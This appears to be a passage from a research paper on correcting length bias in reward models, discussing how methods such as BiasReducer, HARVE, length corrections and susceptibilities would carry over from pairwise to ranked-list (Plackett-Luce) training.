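The reward models in these experiments learned from pairs. ODIN's data came as ranked lists, but ODIN split each list into all its possible pairs. Most of the methods should still carry over to training on full rankings, because they act on the scores of single responses.

Post-training corrections work unchanged with ranking losses. BiasReducer and HARVE require a single score and a linear reward head, but not a particular training method. The length corrections and the median method also don't depend on how the model was trained. DPO has no reward head to edit, but a corrected reward model can rank the lists used for DPO training.

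With two scores, a developer can apply Plackett-Luce or a rank-weighted loss to the sum $r^Q + r^L$ and keep the penalties. The developer only has to choose how to group the responses for the correlation, since a list of four has no single winner and loser. Grouping by rank would be closest to grouping by winner and loser. Joint training with attribute ratings is just as simple, because the rating term already treats each response separately, though the theorem would need a new proof.

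Susceptibilities need the most work to adapt to rankings. Each list would have one weight, so if one comparison in a list rewards content and another rewards padding, both would have to be weighted up or down together. Negative weights are harder still. Swapping the winner and loser reverses a pair, but reversing a whole ranking doesn't simply reverse the Plackett-Luce weights, as in Stata's example of job applicants.
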